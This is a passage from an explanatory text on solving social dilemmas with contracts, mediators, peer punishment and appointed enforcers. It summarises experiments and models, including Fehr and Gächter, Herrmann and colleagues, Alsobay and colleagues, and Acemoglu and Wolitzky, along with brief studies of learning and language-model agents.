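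Rose could propose that Bill pay her 0.9 if both cooperate and that a lone defector pay 2.5. Cooperation is then dominant for both, but Rose gets 2.9 and Bill gets 1.1. Tewolde and colleagues describe this unequal division as a drawback of such contracts. A platform that cares about the division could write the contract itself and let the parties only accept or reject it.

### Mediators

A mediator can solve the dilemma without transferring any money. Suppose it publishes a plan to cooperate for both Bill and Rose if both delegate to it, and to defect for the delegating player if only one does.

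| | Rose delegates | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bill delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Bill cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bill always gets more by delegating than by cooperating on his own. He also gets more by delegating than by defecting if Rose delegates (2 instead of 1), and the same if she does not. Delegating is therefore *weakly dominant*, meaning it is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better. Bill loses nothing by delegating, even if he thinks Rose will probably defect.

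If Bill is certain that Rose will defect, however, he has no reason to delegate, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Paying 0.1 to anyone who delegates would remove that equilibrium, because delegating would then be strictly better whatever the other player does.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, get the same result without a shared mediator. In their example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Each lawyer knows which type the other is. Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant, although both spouses remain free to act for themselves.

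Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-player game played once, voluntary commitments of this kind can support the same range of payoffs that the folk theorem gives for repeated games.

Such commitments must avoid circular conditions. If two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. For example, a flexible lawyer needs to know only the other lawyer's type.

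In larger groups, the mediator needs a plan for when only some members delegate. In a public goods game with three players and r = 2, everyone gets 1 if nobody contributes and 2 if all do. If the mediator contributes only when all three delegate, nobody gains by staying out, but one faulty or stubborn agent ends cooperation. If it contributes whenever at least two delegate, the third player can stay out and get 2.33, while the other two get 1.33.

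Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a compromise in which, if only two players delegate, the mediator contributes for them with probability 0.75. The outsider then expects exactly 2, the same as from delegating, and the two delegators expect 1.25 each, which is still better than 1. A slightly lower probability would make staying out strictly worse than delegating.

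Ivanov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a mediator alongside the agents, which learned by trial and error which actions earned them more. In a prisoner's dilemma without a mediator, the agents cooperated less than 1% of the time. With a mediator, they delegated their move to it about 96% of the time, and it learned to cooperate almost always when both agents had delegated and almost never when only one had.

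Ivanov and colleagues compared two ways of training the mediator in the public goods game. A naive mediator maximised the total payoff of the agents that delegated to it. A constrained mediator also had to make delegating at least as good for each agent as staying out. The table shows how often agents delegated and how much of the benefit of full cooperation the group achieved.

| Players | Delegated to naive mediator | Benefit achieved | Delegated to constrained mediator | Benefit achieved |
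|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| 10 | 16% | 1% | 96% | 83% |
| 25 | 12% | 1% | 93% | 82% |

With three players, about two of the three agents delegated to the naive mediator, which matches the calculation above. In larger groups the mediator failed almost completely. A contract that binds only those who sign it encourages the same free riding, because a player who refuses to sign can still benefit from the signatories' contributions.

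Binding agents for longer also helped. In a repeated version with three players, the group achieved 48% of the benefit under the constrained mediator when agents could withdraw after every step, and 99% when each delegation lasted ten steps. Under the naive mediator, the share rose from 15% to 96%. Ivanov and colleagues chose games in which the best joint behaviour was obvious, so these results show that a mediator can learn to attract participants, but not that it can work out what they should do in a complicated environment.

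### What happens when a contract misses something

Haupt and colleagues let agents trained by reinforcement learning agree to binding transfers of reward. They report that these contracts mitigated the dilemmas in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. Learning to use contracts is difficult because agents have to explore both which contracts to accept and how to act under them, so the researchers developed a special training method.

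They also prove that a richer set of possible contracts leads to higher welfare, even if agents observe only part of what happens. A contract that leaves out something important can therefore make agents worse off than a more complete one would. Suppose the payoffs in the cap game assume that the caps are clean, and that handing over a dirty one raises the giver's payoff by 0.3 but lowers the receiver's by 0.6. If the contract covers only whether a cap changes hands, the choice between a clean and a dirty cap is a smaller prisoner's dilemma, and both players will hand over dirty caps and get 1.7 each instead of 2.

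Huang, Tharas and colleagues tested this in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (2026) by prompting five language models to play, without training them for the task. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player also chose between high and low effort, which the contract could not detect. The players negotiated a contract, and another model turned it into code that enforced the terms.

Under these contracts, agents instructed to maximise their own payoff cooperated about 82% of the time, but their efficiency was only about 40%. Many kept to the contract but put in little effort. Agents instructed to maximise the group's total reached almost 100% efficiency, 60 percentage points higher. When there was no hidden effort, the gap was 16 points, which could have been due to chance.

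Huang and colleagues prove that self-interested players must lose some welfare if a contract can't distinguish between situations that call for different actions and the best action in some of them is not in the players' own interest under any available rule. They conclude that designers also need to make agents prosocial. Their experiment supports this conclusion less directly than the proof does, because the prosocial agents were told to aim for the outcome being measured. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can exploit a group of prosocial agents. Where designers can measure effort, adding it to the contract is a safer remedy.

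Enforced terms can also be too strict. In a fishing simulation from the same work, the models often set catch limits far below what the lake could sustain. Efficiency was 0.65 with enforced contracts, compared with 0.84 for self-interested agents without contracts, although the fish lasted somewhat longer with contracts. When a contract was demonstrably inefficient, the agents renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds. A contract that depends on uncertain conditions should therefore include a date for reviewing its limits.

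### What each tool needs

| Tool | What someone must be able to verify | Whether payoff must be transferable | What the executor must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Who defected, with known error rates | No, but the defector must have enough to lose | Impose the fine, even on someone who never agreed to it |
| Contract | Whether each party did what the contract requires | Yes, and the recipient must value the payment | Make the transfer if a party defects |
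| Mediator | Who has delegated | No | Follow the published plan and act for everyone who delegates |

A mediator needs to verify the least, because it chooses the actions of the players who delegate to it and doesn't respond to what the others do. But the players have to give it control. For example, a mediator could run two companies' automated pricing or routing, but it could not lend a farm's machinery unless it controlled the machinery.

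A contract is probably easier for the farms, because both can see whether a machine arrived and money is worth about the same to each. The payment for failing to lend would have to exceed 4, or 5 if a farm could prove only 80% of the other's failures. If the machines often arrive in poor condition, the farms should also agree on an inspection at handover and a price for damage. Otherwise, each can keep to the contract by lending its worst machine.

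## Letting participants punish each other

A contract needs someone who can penalize defectors. A group without such a person can let its members pay to fine each other. A fine can punish a defector without hurting the other members, whereas withholding a contribution hurts them too.

### The standard experiment

Researchers usually study peer punishment in a public goods game with four players. Each player gets 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put in the pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so r is 1.6. The players then see what everyone contributed and can spend tokens to punish each other. Each token spent takes three tokens from the punished player.

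Suppose Bill keeps all 20 of his tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs. He forgoes the 8 that his own contribution would have returned to him, so he gains 12. Four punishment points cancel this gain. They cost Bill 12 and the punishers 4, a total of 16.

| | Bill | Average of the other three | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| Bill keeps his tokens, nobody punishes | 44 | 24 | 116 |
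| Bill keeps his tokens and receives four points | 32 | 22.7 | 100 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 | 80 |

The threat of punishment doesn't lower anyone's earnings if nobody has to carry it out. When players do punish, each point lowers the group's total by 4, while each extra token contributed raises it by only 0.6. A point therefore has to lead to about 6.7 extra tokens in contributions before the group benefits. If Bill responds to four points by contributing all 20 tokens from then on, the group recovers its loss in the second round after the punishment, so it can't recover the loss if only one round is left.

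### Why anyone would pay to punish

Suppose Rose gives Bill the four points and he contributes fully in the next round. She gets back 8 tokens for the 4 she spent. The other two members also get 8 each without spending anything, so everyone would prefer to leave the punishing to someone else, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem. If the group breaks up before the next round, Rose gets nothing back. Selfish players would therefore never punish in a known last round, and the usual backward reasoning implies that they would never punish or contribute in earlier rounds either.

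Many people are willing to punish others even at a loss to themselves. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, attribute this to anger at being exploited, which makes the threat of punishment credible. They cite a model by Fehr and Schmidt in which even a minority of fair-minded players can sustain full cooperation if they can punish. Without punishment, a minority of selfish players can prevent a fair-minded majority from cooperating.

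Reciprocity can also give selfish players a reason to punish. Suppose everyone will stop contributing for good if Rose fails to punish Bill. She would save 4 tokens now by not punishing him but lose 12 in every later round, so she punishes if δ is at least 0.25. In the same game, grim trigger without fines requires δ to be at least 0.5. Fines backed by reciprocity can therefore work among less patient players, but only if the others can see whether Rose punished.

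In a 2003 paper, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues gave an evolutionary explanation of altruistic punishment. Punishers lose little when free riders are rare. If someone free rides in one round out of a hundred, a member who always spends 4 tokens on punishment loses an average of only 0.04 tokens per round compared with one who never punishes. In their model, competition between groups can outweigh this small loss. The model explains how punishment can persist better than how it starts, because a lone punisher among many free riders suffers constant losses. In a later model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, members punish only after enough others have signalled that they will join in, so each loses little by punishing.

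### Higher contributions in early experiments

Fehr and Gächter tested whether people punish when they have no material reason to. They had 112 students in Zurich play ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group of four for each set of ten rounds, while others joined a new group every round. Unlike in the standard version, each punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round, and the punisher's cost rose from 1 token for one point to 30 for ten. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens.

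| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the last round of the fixed groups, 82.5% of participants contributed everything when punishment was possible, and 53% contributed nothing when it was not. Contributions jumped as soon as the researchers introduced punishment, before anyone had used it, and fell as soon as they removed it. The players evidently expected others to punish low contributions. Those who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the rest of their fixed group did receive an average of 6.8 punishment points, which cost them about two-thirds of their earnings for the round.

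The two researchers published another experiment in 2002, in which players knew they would never meet the same person twice. According to Sigmund (2007), the players had six rounds without punishment and then six with it. Contributions fell in the first six rounds and rose quickly in the next six. Punishers could not benefit from reforming a free rider, because his later contributions would go to other people.

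These results are for contributions, which overstate the benefit to the group. In the fixed groups, the rise from 7.5 to 17.0 tokens was worth 5.7 tokens per person per round, before subtracting what players spent on punishing others and lost when punished.

### When the gains cover the costs

Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) compared games of 10 and 50 rounds in groups of three. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013), a review of 83 studies, reports that punishment raised contributions by 0.71 standard deviations in the short games and 1.95 in the long ones. In the long games, the gains from cooperation grew and the costs of punishment shrank until the gains outweighed the costs, according to Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*. Average earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth round, when players had no future rounds to consider.

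Dreber and colleagues found a less favourable result in *Winners don't punish* (2008), which added costly punishment to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two people. The option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings. The people who earned most tended not to punish, and usually responded to defection by defecting. In a two-player game, defecting in return already hurts only the original defector, so paying extra to punish him adds little.

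The target may also retaliate. In an experiment published in 2008, Nikos Nikiforakis let players punish those who had just punished them, and they did so in response to about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, and the groups earned less than groups that could not punish. At the standard prices, if Bill has a 25% chance of retaliating with four points of his own, Rose can expect to lose 3 tokens on top of the 4 she spends. That leaves her almost no profit from one round of better behaviour by Bill, and she could lose much more if the two keep retaliating.

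### People who punish cooperators

Some players punish those who contributed as much as they did, or more. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter measured this in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008) by running the standard experiment with 1,120 students in 16 participant pools. Each group stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The table gives average contributions in six of the pools. The last column is the change in contributions multiplied by 0.6, which is how much the change was worth to each player per round before any punishment costs.

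| Participant pool | Without punishment | With punishment | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | 5.2 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | 5.5 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | 1.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.4 |

Punishment increased contributions in 11 pools and made no significant difference in the other five. There was no gain in Muscat or Athens, and in Samara, using just 0.3 points per player per round would have cancelled the whole gain.

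The pools differed little in how harshly they punished free riders but greatly in how harshly they punished cooperators. Those that punished cooperators most contributed least. Across all groups, an extra point of punishment for free riders was associated with about half a token more in contributions, and an extra point for cooperators with 1.3 to 2.2 tokens less. Punishing cooperators may therefore lower contributions more than punishing free riders raises them.

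Revenge probably explains much of this. Players who had received more punishment in one round punished cooperators more in the next. Nobody told them who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Hiding the punishers' identities therefore doesn't prevent revenge and may direct it at innocent people.

Herrmann and colleagues found that people punished cooperators more in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. They conclude that informal punishment works best alongside effective legal institutions. This suggests that peer punishment is a poor substitute for courts. Balliet and Van Lange also find that punishment raises contributions more in societies where people trust each other. Their evidence is only partly independent of Herrmann and colleagues' findings, because 15 of the 83 studies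 they analyzed come from that experiment.

National differences in the punishment of cooperators may depend on whether feuds have time to develop. Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*, had people in Britain, the United States, Morocco and Turkey play a single round with punishment, so nobody could take revenge in a later round. Punishment of cooperators differed little between the four countries. The British and American participants still contributed more, mainly because they expected others to contribute more. They were also more likely to expect punishment if they didn't contribute.

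### Whether people punish like this outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that the experiments show what people do when researchers let them punish each other, but not what sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. He found little evidence that individuals in small societies punish free riders at substantial loss to themselves. Anthropologists more often describe gossip, ridicule and ostracism, or punishment that the community organises, so that no one person bears much of the burden.

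Fehr and Gächter had given examples from outside the laboratory. During the 1979 oil crisis, American drivers fought with people who pushed into queues for petrol, and one driver shot a queue-jumper dead. During the 1984 miners' strike in Britain, communities boycotted shops and cinemas and expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs. The fights over petrol were clearly peer punishment, but most of the sanctions during the strike involved refusing to deal with someone, which is multilateral reciprocity.

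Defenders of peer punishment can reply that an effective threat rarely has to be carried out, as with the Maghribi traders' boycotts. In the 50-round games, punishment cost less as cooperation became established, so someone who watched only the later rounds might have underestimated its importance. Researchers can test this in a laboratory by removing the option to punish and seeing whether contributions fall, but they can seldom do so in a village.

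Direct field evidence also comes from the Turkana, herders in East Africa who have no central government. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported in 2011 that the Turkana beat or fine men who desert or show cowardice on cattle raids. This shows that punishment can support large-scale cooperation without a state. But the community decides on these punishments together, so the case fits Guala's account better than it fits the idea of an angry individual punishing a stranger at a personal loss.

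### Testing 360 versions of the game

Most experiments on punishment change one or two features of the game and hold the rest fixed. When two experiments produce conflicting results, it is hard to tell which of their differences is responsible. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues varied 14 features at once in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (2026; preprint 2025). They tested 360 conditions with 7,100 participants, who made 147,618 decisions.

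Groups had 2 to 20 members and played 1 to 30 rounds. Each coin a player contributed returned 0.06 to 0.7 coins to each member. A unit of punishment cost 1 to 4 coins, and each coin spent took 1 to 4 coins from the target. The researchers also varied whether players could chat, reward each other, see each other's earnings, see who had punished whom and know when the game would end. Players could contribute any amount in some games and had to contribute all or nothing in others. Their coins started either in their own accounts (opt-in) or in the common pot, from which they could withdraw them (opt-out).

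The researchers ran each version of the game with and without punishment. In the first wave, they spread the versions evenly over the range of possibilities and ran most of them only once with punishment and once without. In the second, they chose 20 new versions at random, registered them publicly in advance and ran each 8 to 12 times with punishment and 8 to 12 times without.

They measured welfare on a scale where 0% is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 100% is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. In the standard game, those totals are 80 and 128 per round, so a group that earns 104 after punishment costs scores 50%.

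| | Without punishment | With punishment | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave, average | 71% | 63% | −11% |
| First wave, best result | 56% | 80% | +43% |
| First wave, worst result | 78% | 44% | −44% |
| Second wave, average | 72% | 68% | −5.5% |
| Second wave, best result | 63% | 81% | +29% |
| Second wave, worst result | 72% | 40% | −44% |

Punishment increased contributions by 7 to 8 percentage points in both waves, but on average the groups ended up no better off, and probably worse off. The average loss in the second wave is small enough that it could be due to chance.

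Punishment helps in some settings and harms in others, but its effects are probably smaller than the extremes of the widely quoted range, a 43% improvement and a 44% reduction. The 43% comes from the first wave, where the researchers ran each game so few times that they had to group similar games together afterward. The second wave's 29% is more reliable, but even there, the best and worst of 20 uncertain estimates will usually look more extreme than the true effects. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between versions account for 37% of the variation in the second wave's results, and sampling error for the rest.

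### Which conditions predict a gain

Alsobay and colleagues used the first wave to train five statistical models to predict what a group would earn with punishment. The models' inputs were the features of the game and how well groups did in it without punishment. They then tested the models on the 20 new versions. The most accurate was a form of linear regression that allowed every pair of features to interact. Its typical error was 4.5% of what a fully cooperative group would earn, compared with 6.6% for always predicting the first-wave average and 7.1% for assuming that punishment had no effect.

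The researchers also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to make the same predictions. The average forecast of each group was hardly better than always predicting the first wave's average. None of the 553 people beat the best model, though the best member of the public came very close. Only six of the academics had been recruited because they had written papers on public goods games. The researchers registered the models' predictions after the games had taken place but before collecting the human forecasts, and acknowledge that a stricter procedure was possible.

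To find out which features mattered, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time across the new versions and measured how much worse the best model's predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in error when scrambled | Effect on how well punishment works |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Helps |
| Money starts in the pot (opt-out) | 18% | Helps if players can withdraw any amount, harms if it is all or nothing |
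| Number of rounds | 11.5% | More rounds help, but only if players can chat |
| Players can also reward each other | 4.6% | Helps |
| Return on contributions | Small | A higher return helps slightly |
| Cost and strength of punishment | About zero | No clear effect |

Communication mattered about three times as much as any other feature. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players who can talk agree on what they expect from each other, and can avoid punishing one free rider too much and another too little, but the experiment did not test these explanations. Chat can also have unintended effects. In one game that allowed rewards, 15 players agreed to spend all their coins rewarding each other in every round, and earned far more than they would have from full contributions. The researchers excluded that game from the results.

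The finding about the number of rounds partly conflicts with that of Gächter, Renner and Sefton, whose groups benefited from a long game even though they could not talk. Their long games had 50 rounds, compared with at most 30 here, so punishment may take longer to benefit groups that cannot discuss it. A designer who expects a relationship of ten or twenty rounds cannot count on time alone to make punishment beneficial.

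Seeing what others earned reduced the benefit of longer games with chat. It also reduced the benefit of opt-out when players could withdraw any amount, and increased the harm of opt-out when withdrawal was all or nothing. Players could always see each other's contributions, so this result isn't evidence against monitoring contributions. People may lose their motivation to contribute or punish when they see that those who do neither earn more, though again the experiment cannot confirm this.

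It is surprising that the cost and strength of punishment have a negligible effect, because deterrence depends on both. Alsobay and colleagues say that the context may matter more, or that their model may have learned accidental patterns from the first wave. Another possibility is that stronger punishment deters more free riding but reduces payoffs more when people use it, so the effects on welfare roughly cancel out. The largest punishment should still exceed the gain from free riding, but making it much larger is unlikely to help a group that punishes badly.

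All the participants in the second wave, and most in the first, came from an online panel in the United States, Britain and Canada, so the results provide little evidence about places where people often punish cooperators. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warns against treating the results as advice on real policies and recommends running a similar experiment in the relevant setting.

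### What a designer should check first

A designer should first check whether members can talk to each other, since this is the best predictor of success and often easy to change. If they cannot, letting them talk is a better first step than letting them punish each other. The designer should then measure how well the group cooperates without punishment, because a group that already achieves 90% of the possible gain stands to lose far more from punishment than it could gain.

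The value of peer punishment also depends on whether members could simply exclude a free rider from something, such as the village mill. Punishment is more useful when everyone shares the benefit and nobody can withhold anything from one person alone.

If punishment still looks promising, the designer should run matched groups with and without it and compare their earnings after all costs. Suppose that in the standard game, punishment raises average contributions from 12 tokens to 16, which earns each member an extra 2.4 tokens per round. If members hand out an average of 0.8 points each per round, they lose an average of 3.2 tokens each, so the group is worse off even though contributions have risen. If they later need only 0.2 points each, the loss falls to 0.8 tokens and the group is better off. The trial should therefore last long enough to show whether punishment becomes rarer, and should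 include the last round if the real arrangement has a known end.

For other payoffs, let k be the amount that one token of punishment takes from its target. Each token spent on punishment must bring in more than (1 + k)/(r − 1) tokens of extra contributions. With k = 3, the threshold is 6.7 at r = 1.6 and 4 at r = 2.

The trial should also record who punishes whom. If many punishment points go to members who contributed at least as much as the punisher, or if people who receive points soon hand out more, making punishment cheaper or stronger will probably make things worse. The members could try agreeing in advance on what deserves punishment and how much, or choosing whether to allow it. If the feuds continue, the designer should take the power to punish away from individual members and consider a specialised enforcer. The results apply only to participants like those in the trial, so a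 designer cannot use students to predict how villagers will behave, or use either group to predict how language-model agents will.

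## Appointing an enforcer and keeping the enforcer honest

If Rose does all the punishing for her group, pursuing each free rider takes effort, which she could save by ignoring free riders. A salary doesn't solve this by itself, because she could collect it and still punish no one. She will punish only if failing to do so would leave her worse off than punishing.

In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) analyse this problem as a repeated dilemma. In their solution, the enforcer disciplines the other members by punishing them, and the members discipline the enforcer by threatening to stop cooperating.

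### Why an enforcer would punish

Suppose a group of k + 1 people faces the same dilemma in every round. If all of them are *producers*, each chooses an effort level x, which lowers the producer's own payoff by x and gives every other member a benefit of f(x). This benefit rises with x, but at a decreasing rate. Producers get no benefit from their own effort, so in a single round each does best by making none.

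Without an enforcer, the group can do no better than grim trigger. A producer who works gets k·f(x) − x in every round, while one who shirks gets k·f(x) once and nothing afterwards. The highest effort that the group can sustain is therefore the one at which

x = δk·f(x).

Suppose Rose becomes the enforcer. She stops producing but still benefits from the effort of the k remaining producers. After seeing who has worked, she can spend y to punish a producer, who then loses g(y). The function g, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call the enforcement technology, depends more on how much Rose must spend and risk to investigate and catch the offender than on how painful the punishment is.

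If Bill shirks, Rose punishes him once and everyone returns to normal in the next round. If she fails to punish him, all the producers stop working for good. Two conditions then set the highest effort that the group can sustain:

x = g(y)

y = (δ/(1 − δ))·k·f(x).

Bill saves effort x by shirking but loses g(y) when Rose punishes him, so g(y) must be at least x to deter him. Rose saves y by letting him off but loses k·f(x) in every later round, so she will punish him only if y is no more than those rounds are worth to her. The threat against her is credible for the same reason that grim trigger is.

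### Why a boycott can weaken the punishment

Let f(x) = √x, k = 4 and δ = 0.3, and suppose that each unit Rose spends on punishment reduces the offender's payoff by *a* units, so g(y) = a·y. This simplifies Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, in which each extra unit of punishment does less harm than the one before. The total payoff is highest when each producer makes an effort of 4, which economists call the *first-best* level.

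Five producers without an enforcer can sustain an effort of 1.44. If Rose becomes the enforcer and a = 1, the other four can sustain 2.94. Each then gives her a benefit of 1.71, so she gets 6.86 per round, and the later rounds are worth 2.94 to her now. She is therefore willing to give up as much as 2.94 to punish Bill, which is just enough to deter him from shirking.

Formal and informal sanctions sometimes reinforce each other in practice, so one might expect the group to deter Bill better by also withdrawing cooperation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider a combination they call *repentance*. After Rose punishes Bill, Bill works at the usual level for one round while the other producers do nothing (full repentance) or work less than usual (partial repentance).

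| Harm per unit of Rose's effort (a) | Effort sustained by enforcer alone | Effort sustained by enforcer plus full repentance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.44 | 2.16 |
| 1.0 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| 1.1 | 3.56 | 3.22 |

Repentance helps when a is below 1 and does harm when a is above 1. Suppose that a is 1.1 and the producers make an effort of 3.56. If the other three stop working for a round, Bill loses 1.70 after discounting. Rose also benefits from their work, so her reward for punishing Bill shrinks by 1.70 too. She will then put 1.70 less into punishing him, which reduces his punishment by 1.87. Bill's total loss is therefore 0.17 smaller with the boycott than without it.

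Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main result is that the group deters shirking best by leaving punishment entirely to the enforcer, provided each unit of the enforcer's effort always does the offender at least one unit of harm. If enforcement is less effective, the group should use both threats. When each extra unit of punishment does less harm than the one before, partial repentance can be best. The producers then hold back just enough to keep Rose willing to punish Bill until one more unit of her effort would do him only one unit of harm.

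The result depends on Rose and Bill benefiting from the same effort. If producers can shut out an offender without shutting out anyone else, ostracism replaces repentance in the best arrangement.

Rose should not punish Bill several times for one offence, because he would have less reason to work while he was still facing punishment, and his work is part of her reward. Spreading each punishment over several rounds would also deter him less from shirking in every round, because much of the punishment would come later, when it matters less to him.

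### When a group gains from an enforcer

An enforcer doesn't produce anything, so the other members must work harder to make up for losing a producer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that if the group can't reach the first-best level with or without an enforcer, it does better without one when each unit of the enforcer's effort lowers an offender's payoff by at most (1 − δ)/(1 + δk) units, which is 0.32 in the example. They also prove that an enforcer raises the effort each producer can sustain if the members are patient enough, the group is large enough or the enforcement is effective enough.

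They conclude that appointing an enforcer is then optimal, but higher effort per producer does not guarantee a higher total payoff. The table shows this for δ = 0.3 and a = 1.

| Group | Effort per producer | Total payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 5 producers | 1.44 | 16.8 |
| 4 producers and an enforcer | 2.94 | 15.7 |
| 8 producers | 4.41 | 82.3 |
| 7 producers and an enforcer | 9.00 | 84.0 |

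With these payoffs, even a perfectly effective enforcer could not help the group of five, because four producers working at the first-best level generate a total of only 16. When a = 1, a group needs at least eight members to gain from having an enforcer. In a group of eight, the enforcer gets 21 per round and each producer gets 9, which is less than the 10.3 each member would get if all eight produced. The members might still agree to choose an enforcer by lot, since each could then expect 10.5.

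Patience increases what an enforcer can achieve more than what reciprocity can. Punishing lowers Rose's payoff once and raises it in every later round, whereas a producer under grim trigger has to keep working. But patience also makes an enforcer less necessary. In this example, producers can sustain the first-best level by themselves once δ reaches 0.5. An effective enforcer is more useful when the members expect little future together. At δ = 0.2, five producers get 12.8 in total, while four producers and an enforcer with a = 1.5 get 15.

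Acemoglu and Wolitzky give everyone the same discount factor, but Bill's patience doesn't appear in the condition x = g(y). This suggests that an enforcer who stays for a long time could discipline people who take part only once. For example, a marketplace that expects to operate for years might deter a seller who plans to leave tomorrow, if it can collect the fine before the seller leaves.

An enforcer also makes cooperation less vulnerable to mistakes. If each of five producers shirks by accident in 1% of rounds, grim trigger ends cooperation after about 20 rounds on average. With four producers and an enforcer who overlooks 1% of offences, cooperation ends only when a producer and the enforcer fail in the same round, which happens about once in 2,500 rounds. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite accounts, including a study of Somalia, of how small transgressions could start major feuds in societies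 with weak or absent states. Milder forms of reciprocity can also survive mistakes, so vulnerability to mistakes is a stronger argument against grim trigger than against reciprocity in general.

### Paying for enforcement in advance

Rose needs no salary in this model because she shares in what the producers create. If an enforcer needs one, each member would rather the others paid it, so the second-order free-rider problem returns. Under *pool punishment*, members pay into a fund for punishing free riders before they know whether there will be any. For example, a village that hires a guard has to pay the guard even in a year without thefts.

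*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) compares pool punishment with peer punishment in an evolutionary model. Members of random groups of five can each join a project or stay out and get 1. Each contribution of 1 is tripled and divided among the other participants, so everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 0 if nobody does. Pool punishers pay another 0.7 in advance, so they get 1.3 each in a group of only pool punishers. Peer punishers pay 0.7 for each free rider they punish, so they pay nothing extra when everyone contributes. People copy those who earn more and occasionally try something else at random.

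The table shows which punishers are common in the long run in a population of 100, when people copy success reliably and rarely experiment.

| Punishment available | Fines for free riders only | Fines also for those who do not punish or pay for punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Peer only | 94% peer punishers | 94% peer punishers |
| Pool only | 14% pool punishers | 100% pool punishers |
| Both | 95% peer punishers | 100% pool punishers |

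Fining second-order free riders makes little difference under peer punishment, because nobody can identify them while everyone is contributing. Their numbers can grow by chance until too few punishers are left to stop free riders from taking over. Pool punishment is more stable because members who fail to pay into the pool are visible at once. But in this example it costs each member 0.7 per round, or 35% of what they would get under peer punishment when everyone contributes.

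Neither kind of punishment becomes established in this model unless people can stay out of the project. Free riders take over if participation is compulsory. When people can choose, they leave once free riding becomes common, since they get more by staying out. A few contributors can then start again, and each new start gives punishers another chance.

*Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) shows that voluntary participation is unnecessary if people interact only with their neighbours. Perc simulated people on a grid and recorded whether payments into the pool covered the cost of punishing all the free riders. In one set of simulations, punishers paid 1 into the pool, and contributors who did not pay into it were fined half as much as free riders. When the full fine was 1.99, non-payers lost slightly less than the payment they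 had avoided and completely replaced the punishers, but when it was 2.01, the punishers replaced the non-payers.

The pool could stay solvent with up to half the population free riding, but never while contributors who refused to pay into it survived. Perc acknowledges that the outcome changes so abruptly partly because he assumes, for simplicity, that punishment is unconditional. His simulated institution also keeps fining people when it is in deficit, which a real one could do only with loans or outside support.

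Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, studied large groups with compulsory participation and no fixed neighbours. Their punishment institution needs a minimum number of payers, and any further payers share its cost. A population of payers is stable if the fine for not paying exceeds each payer's share of the cost and the fine for free riding exceeds that share plus the contribution to the public good. Universal free riding is also always stable, so the institution can last once enough people support it but cannot grow from a few supporters.

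In one of their examples, groups of 50 need at least ten payers. Each pays 1.5 if only ten pay and 0.3 if everyone does. Free riders face a fine of 3, and contributors who don't pay face a fine of 0.6. When 25% of the population pay at the start, another 10% contribute without paying, and the remaining 65% free ride, the payers take over. When 25% pay, 30% contribute without paying, and 45% free ride, the institution collapses and free riders take over, even though they start with a smaller share than in the first case.

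This happens because few members have joined at first, so each payer's share is about 1.2, twice the fine for not paying. Contributors who don't pay therefore do better than payers and become more common, until there are too few payers to support the institution. A founder who counts only the free riders could miss this danger. It would be safer to set this fine above the initial share.

### Whether people choose to pay

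The first experiment on punishment in a public goods game, published by Yamagishi in 1986, already used a pool. Players decided whether to pay for sanctions before they contributed to the public good. A later replication with 48 groups of four Americans reproduced the main findings. The Americans trusted others more than the Japanese participants had and cooperated more without sanctions, but the two nationalities did not differ as predicted in how much they paid for sanctions.

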